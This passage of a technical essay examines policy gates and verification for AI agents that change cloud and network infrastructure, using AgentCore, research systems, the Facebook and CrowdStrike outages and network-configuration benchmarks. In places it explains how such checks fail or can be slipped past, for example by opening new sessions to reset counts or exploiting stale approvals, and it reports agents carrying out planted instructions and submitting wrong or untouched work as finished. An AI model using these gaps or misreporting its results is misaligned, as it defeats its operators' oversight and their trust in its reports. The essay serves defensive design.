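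A Terraform plan gives the gate much more information than a single tool call does. If an agent edits one line of a Terraform file and the edit forces Terraform to destroy and recreate a database, the agent may not realise it, but the plan lists the destruction. The plan is still incomplete, because some values, such as the address of a new server, are known only when Terraform applies it.

The system can also change after the gate has approved the plan. Suppose a gate approves deleting a staging volume at 10:00, an engineer moves a live service onto that volume at 10:05, and the agent applies the plan at 10:10. The gate's decision was correct at 10:00, but the deletion causes an outage. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

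Terraform gives some protection if a team saves the plan to a file and applies that file, because it refuses to apply a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has since changed. Running `apply` without the saved file is riskier because Terraform then computes a new plan, which the gate hasn't checked. Even a saved plan can be out of date, because Terraform's record changes only when someone uses Terraform. If the engineer moved the service by hand, the plan would still look current. A team can shorten the gap between approval and execution by letting approvals expire and by checking again just before execution. To close the gap, the cloud provider has to test the condition as it carries out the change, for example by deleting the volume only if it is still labelled "staging".

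AgentCore has this gap too. The interceptor reads the label moments before the deletion, which is good enough in most cases if it reads a live inventory. If it reads a copy refreshed nightly, the label can be a day old.

### Harm that accumulates

Suppose the deployment agent misunderstands a request to tidy up and deletes fifty staging volumes in ten minutes. The policy above allows every deletion, because each volume is a staging volume and Cedar evaluates each request separately. A gate on Terraform plans would flag fifty deletions in one plan, but not fifty separate tool calls. No sensible change to the condition on a single request would help, because the company wants the agent to be able to delete a staging volume now and then.

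Stopping the agent takes a stateful rule, which depends on what has already happened. AWS added such rules to AgentCore with Dogwood. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine now records the events of each session, and a policy can count them, add up their arguments or require that one event came before another. For example, a company could forbid a sixth deletion within an hour, or permit the deletion of a production volume only if an approval for that volume arrived in the previous thirty minutes.

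AWS recommends that such a rule count attempts if it sets a limit and completed actions if it requires an earlier step. A denied call counts as an attempt, so an agent that repeats a forbidden request could use up its allowance without deleting anything, which is inconvenient but safe.

InfoQ (2026) reports that policies with temporal conditions, which depend on earlier events, can't use Cedar's automated analysis, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. It also reports that evaluating these policies can take longer as the event log grows. Agents send tool calls in parallel, and a rule that works when calls arrive one after another can fail when they overlap.

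The more serious limitation is that the history covers only one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty count. If a company starts a new session for each cleanup job, fifty jobs can each delete a volume without reaching a limit of five. AWS says that no rewording of the policy can create a limit across sessions. The company would need to keep a count somewhere else, such as in the tool itself or in the cloud account.

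*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) treats permission as something an agent uses up. An application states in advance what the agent may do, to which resource and how many times. One list holds the user's permissions and another holds the application's own limits, and a call needs an unused permission on both. The monitor subtracts the use before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, because a call that reports failure may still have changed something. If the quota is five deletions, the monitor refuses the sixth, regardless of how the volume is labelled.

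When permissions can be used only a limited number of times, widening one can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an agent may delete each of two objects, A and B, once. The monitor searches the permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of B and the second allows one deletion of A, so the agent can delete A and then B. Now suppose an administrator widens the first permission to cover either object. Deleting A uses up the first permission, and the monitor then refuses the deletion of B because the remaining permission covers only A. The agent could instead delete A twice, which the original permissions did not allow.

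Agenra therefore uses Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs, to check whether each revision of the permissions still allows every sequence of calls that used to work. In a test of 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. This is encouraging, but the test was small and written by the people who built Agenra. A certified revision can still be unsafe. In one task that allows a single email, raising the quota preserved every workflow but permitted a second email.

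The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time, so an agent that deletes volumes in parallel would have to queue its requests. They also assume that tools return the same results under the old and new permissions. They don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the tools, which has to be correct for the guarantee to hold.

### A measured test of gates that read the database

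*Reason Less, Verify More* measured what gates add in practice, using simulated airline customer service. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids, and report success. A cloud API that deletes any volume the caller's token covers works much the same way.

The researchers wrote four gates as short Python functions. The gates block ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read. The main agent used gpt-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model, and gpt-4.1 simulated the customer. The agent attempted 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates.

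Without gates, the agent succeeded in 29.6% of the 250 attempts. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. With the gates, the success rate rose to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 attempts per condition gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

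A newer model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers call this result suggestive because they didn't repeat it and the confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates activated in 43 of the model's 250 attempts, which shows that a stronger model still tried to make forbidden changes.

Almost all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. The researchers compared the blocked calls with the correct solution to each task and found that all 161 of this gate's rejections were right. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections were right, so it mostly blocked legitimate changes.

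Gates didn't help everywhere. In a retail setting, where the tools already refuse invalid requests, success fell from 40 of 64 attempts to 37, and the researchers attribute most of that loss to a bug in a gate. On a benchmark of general tool use, the gate blocked nothing in 200 test cases, and the score barely changed. Agents also don't always find another way to finish a task after a block. In one airline task, the gate kept blocking the agent's calls, and all five attempts failed. With gpt-5.2, results got worse on three tasks in which gates had blocked calls.

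The researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they used to write them, so gates written for unfamiliar tasks might do less well. Their software also allows an action if its gate crashes, which avoids false blocks in an experiment but would be a bad choice for protecting production storage.

### What a gate can enforce in principle

Some rules cannot be enforced by any gate of this kind. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives the limits mathematically. Its first result assumes that the gate receives correct facts, such as the label that the volume policy relies on. Under that assumption, the gate can enforce a rule without ever blocking a compliant agent only if every violation happens at a definite step and the gate can track the relevant history. "Never delete a production volume" meets both conditions, as does "no more than five deletions a day" if the gate has a trustworthy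 clock.

Ray's example of a rule that doesn't qualify is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The gate has to allow or block the payment before anyone can tell whether the confirmation will come. It can't reverse a payment it has allowed, and blocking one may stop an agent that was going to comply. The infrastructure version would be "every temporary firewall opening must eventually be closed". A company can set a deadline and have another program close the opening when time runs out, but enforcement then depends on that program as well as the gate.

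A second result is that no program can always determine whether a policy will ever block anything if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can determine this if counters only go up, policies compare them only with fixed numbers, and a few other restrictions are met. The restricted language still covers spending caps, quotas and rules like "send nothing after the user withdraws access". Stateful rules can therefore still allow some automated analysis, although Dogwood's currently allow none.

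The rest of Ray's results do not assume that the facts are correct. Some rules depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information, and a language model will sometimes judge this wrongly. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate actions. Adding software around the judge cannot improve the best available trade-off unless it brings in new information. A designer can use examples to set a threshold that keeps the expected rate of missed violations below a target, provided that the violations in use resemble the examples and nobody has tampered with the judge's input. But this guarantee can be worthless in practice. When Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions with a target of 5%, the procedure set a threshold for every judge that blocked everything.

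Blocking also changes what an agent does next, so records of an agent running without a gate can't fully predict how it will behave with one. Ray showed this with an agent that sometimes encountered planted instructions it should have ignored. One judge reduced the number of times the agent carried them out from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but the judge blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. When Ray compared 389 matching tasks with and without this judge, 34 failures occurred only without it and 5 only with it. Those 5 wouldn't have appeared in any log of the ungated agent. Similarly, LOG_ONLY mode shows which calls a policy would have blocked but not what the agent would have tried instead.

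### A second check at the resource

AgentCore's policies apply only to tool calls that pass through the gateway, just as any control checks only the actions that reach it. A second check at the resource itself addresses this limit because it applies to every caller. In AWS's insurance example, the database service filters rows by the caller's own permissions, so even a query that the gateway should have stopped returns only data the caller may see.

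For storage volumes, AWS's ordinary permission system can enforce a similar rule. An administrator can allow the deployment agent's role to delete a volume only if the volume carries a "staging" tag. AWS checks the tag when it receives the deletion request, which also leaves little time between the check and the deletion. But if the inventory takes its labels from the same tags, one wrong tag could let a deletion pass both checks. At least one safeguard should therefore not depend on the label, such as a limit on deletions across the whole account or a waiting period before the provider erases the data.

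## Two automated checks that failed: Facebook in 2021 and CrowdStrike in 2024

The Facebook outage of October 2021 and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 did not involve AI agents. They are relevant to agents because each company relied on an automated check to screen changes before they took effect, and each published an account of why the check failed. At PocketOS, by contrast, the checks that might have saved the database were missing.

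### Facebook: a command the audit tool should have stopped

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than six hours on 4 October 2021. In an engineering post the next day, Facebook (2021) traced the outage to maintenance on its backbone, the private fibre-optic network that links its data centres. Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a cable or update a router. During this maintenance, a command meant only to assess the backbone's available capacity took down all its connections.

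Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The post gives no more detail about the tool, and a spokesman told Communications of the ACM that the company had nothing to add. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool wrongly approved the command or rejected it but failed to block it. Wrong approval would point to faulty rules or data, while a failure to block the command would point to a fault at the enforcement point that better rules wouldn't have fixed.

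A later account by Meta (2023), as the company is now called, says that the operation drained traffic from all the backbone routers at once. Draining means moving traffic off a router, and doing this to one router is ordinary maintenance. A check that looked at each router separately could have found nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, it would have needed a rule about the whole backbone, such as a minimum capacity that must stay in service. (Network verification tools test rules of this kind before a change goes live.)

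Another safety mechanism then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run name servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, and the sites advertise routes so that the rest of the internet can find those servers. A site that can't reach the data centres treats its own connection as unhealthy and withdraws its routes, which is sensible when only one site has a fault. But because the backbone was down, every site withdrew its routes, and nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still running.

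Engineers were slow to regain control because their normal remote access used the failed network. The out-of-band access, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too. Many internal tools for investigating outages also needed the name servers, and Meta says responders couldn't see their monitoring systems. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them and the routers were hard to modify by hand. The company still thinks stronger everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

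Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge when the backbone was restored could have endangered equipment from electrical systems to caches. Engineers brought the load back gradually, drawing on "storm" drills in which Facebook takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. But Facebook had never run a drill that simulated the loss of the backbone.

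### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software includes a "sensor" that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of attack. Between releases of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules, which contain configuration data rather than code. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads these files. On 19 July 2024, one of them, Channel File 291, crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of all Windows machines.

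CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor release in February 2024. The release introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file stated that rules of this type had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The update matched the definitions file, so the error was in the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which wrongly makes it sound as though someone had added a stray field to the update.

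Before publishing a rule, CrowdStrike used a program called the Content Validator to check it against the definitions file. A rule using the 21st field passed this check. Engineers wrote the rules in an interface driven by the same file, so both tools were built on the same wrong assumption. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the failure to a bug in the validator. According to the full analysis, the validator compared the rule with the definitions file correctly, but that file was the wrong thing to check against.

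The tests missed the mismatch because they never made the sensor use the 21st value. In all 12 fixed cases of the automated tests, the rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter didn't have to read the value. The new rule type passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released four rules of this type in March and April. Those rules also had the wildcard, and they worked.

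At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The interpreter looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and, with no check to stop it, read past the end of the list into invalid memory. The error occurred in a driver in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so it crashed the whole computer.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike gives three reasons for having released the rules: the March stress test, trust in the validator's checks and the success of the earlier rules. None of the three had required the sensor to read a 21st value, so they made the release seem safer without testing the part that was broken.

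CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to rule files. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rule file after 78 minutes, but millions of machines already had it.

Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the affected machines went into reboot loops. CrowdStrike would normally replace a rule file over the internet, but a computer that keeps crashing may not stay up long enough to download the replacement. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes a fix that involved starting each machine in Windows' safe mode and deleting the file. On 29 July, ten days after the release,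 CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

### The same mistake in an agent's gate

An agent's gate can similarly share an assumption with the tools it protects. AgentCore's schema, for example, is only as accurate as the tool descriptions behind it. If a description says that a tool deletes one volume, but the tool also deletes the volume's backups, the schema will be wrong. A policy based on that schema will still pass the schema check, and a test suite written from the same description will also pass.

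Adding more checks of this kind gives little extra protection, because they all rely on the same source. A better check compares the description with what the tool does. For example, a team could create a disposable volume with a backup, delete the volume through the tool and see whether the backup is still there. At CrowdStrike, the equivalent would have been to load each new rule file into a real sensor before release.

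The wildcard problem can also arise in checks on agent actions. As with a LOG_ONLY trial, months of work on staging volumes do not show how the gate treats a production volume. An auditor should ask which rules have ever refused a request, in use or in a test, because a rule that never has may be correct but has not been shown to work.

### A way back in when the gate is broken

Facebook's out-of-band connection failed when engineers needed it, and the company hasn't explained why. On the mailing list of NANOG (2021), a North American group of network operators, two members discussed the connection without claiming inside knowledge. One argued that an emergency connection that depends on the main network in any way isn't out-of-band. The other guessed that Facebook's connection reached only a few routers in each data centre.

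Such dependencies can appear without anyone intending them. Meta (2022) describes BellJar, a test system that isolates a set of virtual machines from the company's other systems. Engineers list the few services they assume will be working, then try to restart their own system from nothing. The test either passes or fails, and it can run on every new release. It found, for example, that authorisation checks had made emergency tools depend on the company's web front end, so the tools might not have worked in an outage that took the website down.

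A policy gate is an authorisation check, so it can cause the same trouble. If an agent changes a firewall rule and the change cuts the gate off from its policy engine, a gate that fails closed will refuse every request, including the one to restore the old rule. Operators need a separate way to make that repair. It should not use the network, login system or cloud account that the agent can change, and it needs its own access control and log so that it does not become an unguarded route to production.

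After the outage, Meta considered making some of its monitoring more independent by running it on another provider's infrastructure. It rejected the idea because moving everything would cost too much, and it would be hard to decide in advance which data a smaller copy should hold. Engineers would also be less effective using an unfamiliar system during a crisis. This last problem applies to any emergency route, and engineers can address it by practising with the route.

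A later incident at Meta shows why a working recovery route matters. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the scheduler, the software that starts and stops other programs in a data centre. The faulty version wrongly shut down programs, including one that the scheduler depended on, which broke the scheduler. Engineers couldn't install the old version in the usual way because that required a working scheduler.

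This time they had a tool that could start programs without the scheduler. They used it to run a copy of the scheduler with the faulty code switched off, then reversed the change normally. Because Meta had released the new version in stages, only one data centre was affected, and engineers sent its users elsewhere. Most of those users noticed only a short outage. Meta already had software to look for circular dependencies, but it missed this one. The company has since made recovery drills mandatory for its engineers.

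### What the companies changed

Some of the remedies make a check more likely to catch a bad change, and others limit the harm when a check fails.

| Company | Remedy | Makes the check more reliable, or limits the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Compare the number of fields defined with the number supplied whenever it builds the sensor | More reliable |
| CrowdStrike | Test every field of every rule type with something other than a wildcard | More reliable |
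| CrowdStrike | Make the validator refuse rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies | More reliable |
| CrowdStrike | Test every new rule before release, instead of only the first of its type | More reliable |
| CrowdStrike | Hire two outside firms to review the sensor's code, and commission a review of the release process | More reliable, if CrowdStrike acts on the findings |
| CrowdStrike | Stop the interpreter from reading past the end of its list | Limits the harm; this kind of bad rule no longer crashes the computer |
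| CrowdStrike | Release rules in stages, starting with a canary group | Limits the harm |
| CrowdStrike | Let customers choose when and where they receive new rules | Limits the harm |
| Facebook | Look for ways to simulate the loss of the backbone in drills | Limits the harm by speeding up recovery |
| Meta | Test routing changes on an emulated network | More reliable |
| Meta | Update network devices in phases and stop if too many become unhealthy | Limits the harm |
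| Meta | Set common policies and controls for large network changes | Both |

CrowdStrike also corrected the sensor to supply all 21 values, which fixed the defect itself. The small change to the interpreter would have prevented the crashes even with every other mistake in place. Staged release would have helped against a much wider range of errors, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what will go wrong.

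In its post, Facebook promises better testing and drills but does not say what happened to the audit tool. The Meta entries come from Meta (2024), an account of how the company changes the network inside its data centres. According to that account, engineers had been making network changes in various ways, some of them poorly protected. In Meta's example of a phased update, the rollout stops automatically if more than 5% of the devices in a phase fail their health checks.

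Drills have grown more ambitious since 2021. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) reports that the company now cuts power to entire production regions without preparing them first. It worked up to this through tests on new and duplicate regions. During this work, engineers found that the signal telling programs to shut down also stopped the software managing the shutdown, so they let that software ignore the signal.

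### Asking the gate for something it must refuse

Facebook's audit tool may have been broken for some time before anyone noticed. A check that has stopped working looks much like one that has had nothing to refuse. Operators can tell them apart by regularly submitting a harmless request that the policy must refuse and confirming that the check refuses it.

Meta tests its alarms in a similar way. Monitoring failures are often silent, so the company built MonMon, which puts artificial data into the live monitoring systems. Meta says MonMon then checks whether the expected alert appears and whether the on-call engineer is notified in time. The test covers the whole chain from data to notification, although different teams run parts of that chain.

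To test the check on the deployment agent, which may delete only staging volumes, the company could create an empty volume labeled "production". Every hour, a small program would try to delete that volume through the same gateway as the agent, with the same kind of credentials. The program would check that the gateway denies the request and that a matching decision record shows the current policy version. It would also check with the cloud provider that the volume still exists, which would catch a gateway left in LOG_ONLY mode.

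If the gate is broken, the company loses an empty volume and learns about the fault within the hour. The program should then alert someone and suspend the agent's permission to delete anything until that person finds the cause.

One test request isn't enough, because a gate that refuses everything would pass. The program should also try to delete an empty staging volume and confirm that the deletion succeeds. Each important rule needs its own test request, including one for an unlabelled volume, because a fault in an untested rule can go unnoticed, as it did with CrowdStrike's 21st field. The tests should run again after every change to the policy, the gateway or the tools.

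The test request has to be sent to a target where it can do no harm, and for some rules no such target exists. For example, nobody should test a backbone's audit tool by sending the live network a command that would shut the network down. Engineers can use a laboratory copy of the network instead, but that tests only the copy of the tool installed there. Nobody can say whether such a test would have found Facebook's bug without knowing what the bug was.

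Refusal tests also can't find a mistake that the testers share. CrowdStrike's engineers believed the sensor supplied 21 values, so they would have expected the validator to accept a rule that used the 21st, and it would have. Trying the rule on one Windows computer would probably have crashed it and exposed the error.

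## Verifying an agent's network configuration before it is deployed

A policy check on a router change needs much more information than a check on a storage action, which can often be decided from one fact about one volume. This is because the effect of a router's configuration line depends on the other routers. Each router advertises the addresses it can reach to its neighbours, the neighbours pass this on, and each router selects the best route it has received. A valid line on one router can therefore redirect traffic on routers whose configuration nobody changed.

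*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, gives an example based on a large university's network. One router connects to a private network. To keep outsiders from reaching it, the operators configure a second router to discard any packet addressed there. Both routers announce a route to the private network with the same routing metric, so a third router splits its traffic between them, and the second router discards the share it receives. Users' connections then work only some of the time. No single configuration line is wrong, so an engineer would have to read the routers' configuration files together to find the fault.

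Few people could do that for a large network. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 231 faulty configurations, the largest with 754 nodes and 200,000 lines. The faults affected less than 1% of the lines on average, but they broke as many as half of a network's requirements.

### From configuration files to a counterexample

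Batfish is a widely used tool that checks a configuration before anyone applies it. The gate gives it the current files with the agent's change included, and Batfish then works in four steps:

1. It parses every router's file and translates the different vendors' languages into one common format.
2. It simulates the routing protocols until the routes settle. This produces a forwarding table for each router, which lists where the router would send each packet or whether it would drop it.
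3. It tests the invariants against these tables. A reachability invariant requires that certain packets arrive, and an isolation invariant requires that certain packets never do.
4. If an invariant fails, it returns a counterexample. This is a specific packet with its starting point, its path and the routes and filter rules it matched on the way.

An ordinary test such as a ping shows what happens to one packet. Batfish covers all possible packets by handling them in large sets, stored as compact logical formulas called binary decision diagrams. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish can analyse networks with thousands of devices in minutes.

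Writing the invariants is harder than it looks. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four meanings, depending on whether it requires all or some of the hosts in each set. A complete search also finds violations that nobody cares about. For example, "host A should reach service B" fails if A can send packets with a forged source address and a switch correctly drops them. Engineers who read through many such results can miss a real fault.

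### A worked example with three routers

Suppose a company has three routers, A, B and C, each linked to the other two. Router A connects the office, whose addresses begin with 10.1. Router C connects a reporting server in 10.3.1.0/24 and the payment system in 10.3.2.0/24. (The notation 10.3.1.0/24 means every address that begins with 10.3.1, and 10.3.0.0/16 means every address that begins with 10.3.) A sends all traffic for 10.3.0.0/16 through B, where a filter drops anything that comes from the office. C sends replies to the office over its direct link to A.

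The company has two invariants:

- **Reachability:** every office computer can reach the reporting server.
- **Isolation:** no packet from the office can reach the payment system.

Staff open a ticket because they can't load their reports. The reporting server is new, and nobody has updated the filter on B. The agent notices the direct link between A and C and changes one line on A:

```
A, before:           10.3.0.0/16 via B
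A, agent's change:   10.3.0.0/16 via C
A, narrower fix:     10.3.0.0/16 via B
                     10.3.1.0/24 via C
```

The reports now load, so the agent has resolved the ticket. But office packets for the payment system also take the direct link, so they no longer go through the filter on B.

| Configuration of A | Reachability | Isolation | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Fails | Holds | (existing fault) |
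| Agent's change | Holds | Fails | Deny |
| Narrower fix | Holds | Holds | Allow |

The counterexample might be a packet from 10.1.0.20 that matches the route "10.3.0.0/16 via C", goes from A to C and reaches 10.3.2.5. This gives the agent enough information to find the narrower fix. The fix works because a router uses the most specific matching route, so only traffic for the reporting server takes the direct link.

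If the company had listed only the reachability invariant, the gate would have approved the agent's first change. It could also have approved the change if the isolation invariant had been badly written, for example as "B drops office packets addressed to the payment system". That invariant still holds after the change, but those packets no longer go to B. The isolation invariant has to name both endpoints and cover every path between them.

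It also has to hold when links fail. Suppose C announces 10.3.0.0/16 to A as a backup route, which A does not use while its link to B works. If that link fails, A switches to the backup, and office packets reach the payment system even with the narrower fix. A check that assumes every link is up would miss this.

A gate can partly make up for a missing invariant by computing the forwarding tables before and after the change and listing the differences. Here, the agent's change lets the office reach two new destinations, and the ticket explains only one of them.

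Agents can also choose the checks themselves. *Aether* (2026) describes agents that read the stated intent of a change and plan how to verify it, instead of running a fixed set of tests. They can combine tools to check, for instance, both reachability and the effect on performance. But the ticket in this example mentions only the reporting server, so a plan based on it could easily leave out the payment system. Such checks are safer alongside a fixed list that the agent can't edit.

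### What the model leaves out

Batfish doesn't run the routers' own software, so its model can differ from the real devices. Most of the errors Brown and colleagues found came from behaviour that vendors don't document. For example, a configuration may tell a router to apply a routing policy that the file doesn't define, and the manual doesn't explain what the router will do with the routes it receives. They rarely ran into bugs or differences between software versions, which people usually blame for such errors. By 2019, the developers were testing undocumented cases on emulated routers, which made errors much less common but can't guarantee that the model matches every device. Model error is a problem for any gate that predicts effects, including one for power-grid commands.

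Batfish's results also depend on conditions outside the configuration files, so someone has to specify which links are up and which routes neighbouring networks announce. If an internet provider later announces an unexpected route, traffic may take a different path even though nobody at the company has changed anything.

A reachability check can also miss temporary faults, because the forwarding tables describe the network after the routes have settled. Routers adopt a change at slightly different moments, and in between they may drop packets or pass them around in a loop. The check doesn't account for load either, so in the example it would pass even if the link between A and C were too slow for all the reporting traffic. Asadli and colleagues note that static analysis alone can't diagnose such temporary and performance-related faults.

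### How well agents configure networks

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents configure networks correctly. Its 96 task templates were based on vendor manuals, tutorials and practice labs, and each had five versions with different addresses and other details. The agents worked on small emulated networks that ran real vendor router software. In up to 20 turns, they could read and change configurations, run diagnostic commands, wait and submit the result. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, and an agent passed a task only if it passed every test.

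The researchers tried four models, each with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons longer before acting, for a total of 3,840 runs.

| Model | Thinking | Tasks passed | Wrong result submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | Off | 4.6% | 12.1% |
| qwen3-8B | On | 9.4% | 46.0% |
| qwen3-32B | Off | 23.3% | 37.3% |
| qwen3-32B | On | 42.1% | 40.0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | Off | 65.6% | 14.8% |
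| deepseek-v4-flash | On | 79.4% | 7.9% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | Off | 85.2% | 3.3% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | On | 73.8% | 9.8% |

The last column matters most for unattended use because it shows the runs in which the agent changed the network, got it wrong and submitted the work as finished. The best agent did this in only 3.3% of runs, and in about another 11% it reached the turn limit before completing the task. On a live network, stopping there could leave a change half made, so an agent should work on a copy and the gate should release only complete changes. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger agents may do better.

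Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds:

- **Missing knowledge.** Asked to combine several routes into one in an old protocol called RIP, an agent used a method that belongs to other protocols.
- **Fruitless checking.** An agent kept inspecting the same connections and never finished configuring them.
- **Giving up.** An agent sent a malformed action, received an error and submitted the task without having changed anything. Deepseek-v4-pro submitted untouched tasks in 7.9% of its runs with thinking on, which helps explain its lower score in that mode.
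- **Changing the specification.** An agent replaced the addresses in the task with its own. The configuration made sense, but it was for a different network.

A gate can catch the last kind with a simple check that refuses any change that overwrites an address or identifier set by the task, as the researchers also suggest.

A router, like a cloud tool, can give a misleading report of success. In one successful run, the agent added a second rule to an interface, and the router accepted it but deleted the first without warning. The agent discovered this only when it looked at the routes on another router.

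The pass rates may also be too high, because the tests for unwanted effects cover only what the task explicitly forbids. An agent could pass while leaking routes or cutting off some other part of the network, just as a bad configuration could pass a gate that lacks the relevant invariant.

Giving the agent access to a verifier helps only modestly. Asadli and colleagues let agents call the Batfish verifier while repairing broken configurations. They scored each repair on the requirements that were either broken at the start or broken by the agent. With GPT-5 mini, verifier access reduced the share of these requirements that the agent broke from 4.4% to 1.3%, but it also reduced the share the agent repaired from 45.2% to 40.8%. The researchers suspect that the extra checks made the model more cautious. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, improved on both measures but still repaired only 20%.

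In that experiment the verifier only advised the agent. If the agent used up its 30 steps, the software submitted the agent's work so far, including any new damage. A gate that ran the same checks at the end could have rejected every result that broke a working requirement.

### Staged deployment and timed rollback

Some faults will get past any verifier, so operators also deploy changes in stages, one router or site at a time. But a half-deployed change is itself a configuration, and it can be unsafe even if the final one is safe. Suppose the company in the example moves its filter from B to A and sends all traffic over the direct link. If A's route changes first, the payment system is exposed until the new filter is in place. The gate should verify each intermediate configuration as well as the final one.

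Timed rollback undoes a configuration change that locks out whoever made it. The router applies the new configuration, keeps the old one and starts a timer. If no confirmation arrives in time, it restores the old configuration. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, offers this as an optional feature called confirmed commit, with a default limit of ten minutes. Because the timer runs on the router, rollback can work even when operators are cut off from their own network, as Facebook's were in 2021.

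The confirmation has to depend on the right test. In the example, the agent could make the fault permanent by confirming the change after seeing only that the reports load. It would be better for a separate program to send the confirmation, after checking from an office computer that the reports load and that a connection to the payment system fails.

Even a rollback that works as designed may not restore service. If the change crashes the router, for instance by triggering a software bug, the rollback timer may never run out. If several routers change together and only some receive the confirmation, the network ends up with an unverified mixture of old and new configurations. Even after the old files are restored, neighbouring networks may need time to accept the old routes again, and programs that lost their connections may all try to reconnect at once.

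Other faults appear only after someone has confirmed the change. In Fogel and colleagues' university example, one router also had an incomplete list of a customer's addresses. Nobody would notice while a second router carried the traffic, but if the second router failed, the customer would lose service, long after the timer had stopped. And if an isolation fault has let someone copy payment data, a rollback can't get the data back.

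### Deciding that a change has worked

Confirming a change is harder when a company divides its network among several agents that can each see and control only one part. The division limits the damage one agent can do, but no agent can see the whole result. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system built for this situation. The agents plan and make the changes, but they can't declare their own work complete.

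EvidenceNet relies on a completion contract, a list of the observations needed to show that the change has worked. Each entry names a router, the exact command to run there, the test that the output must pass and a rule for how recent it must be. To show that two routers have connected, for example, the contract requires an observation from each of them. After the change, trusted software runs the commands and stores the results. A gate then accepts the change as complete only if all of these conditions hold:

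- the evidence includes every observation in the contract
- each result came from the right router and the right command, and nobody has altered it
- no configuration command has succeeded anywhere in the network since the observation
- each result passes its test, and results that have to agree with one another do
- a language model that reviews the evidence finds that it supports every entry

The model's approval is necessary, but it can't override a failed check. If anything is missing, the gate fails closed.

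The researchers first replayed 45 recorded sequences of router commands on small test networks. According to a separate evaluator, 32 produced the intended result and 13 didn't, and EvidenceNet's verdicts matched in all 45 cases. A simpler method that used only the commands and the routers' immediate replies rejected all 45 because it had no evidence of the outcome.

In a second test, the researchers tampered with evidence that looked satisfactory. They took it from the wrong router, substituted another record or kept it after a later fault made it out of date. EvidenceNet rejected all 27 cases, while a method that checked only the content of the evidence accepted them all. In the nine out-of-date cases, the network was broken at the time.

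The language model did badly when it had to find problems by itself. The researchers prepared 24 sets of evidence with visible defects that the gate's fixed rules didn't cover, such as an observation contradicted by a later one. Two different models each reviewed every set three times and accepted all 24. A simple program with rules for these defects rejected all 24, but the people who wrote it knew what to look for. A second model's approval is therefore weak evidence that a change has worked, and any defect that someone can define precisely should become a fixed rule.

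EvidenceNet can also let the agents attempt one repair. In tests with three kinds of fault and three attempts at each, all nine repairs succeeded. Every repair sent commands to all three routers, although only one was faulty. This was harmless in the laboratory, but on a production network each unnecessary command could break something.

These results cover only six tasks on small networks with one type of router software. The researchers wrote both the contracts and the evaluator's tests, so the perfect agreement doesn't show how often a real operator would forget a requirement. EvidenceNet also relies on routers to report their state accurately, and it can't detect changes made outside the system. It has no staged deployment or rollback of its own.

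### Should agents deploy verified changes unattended?

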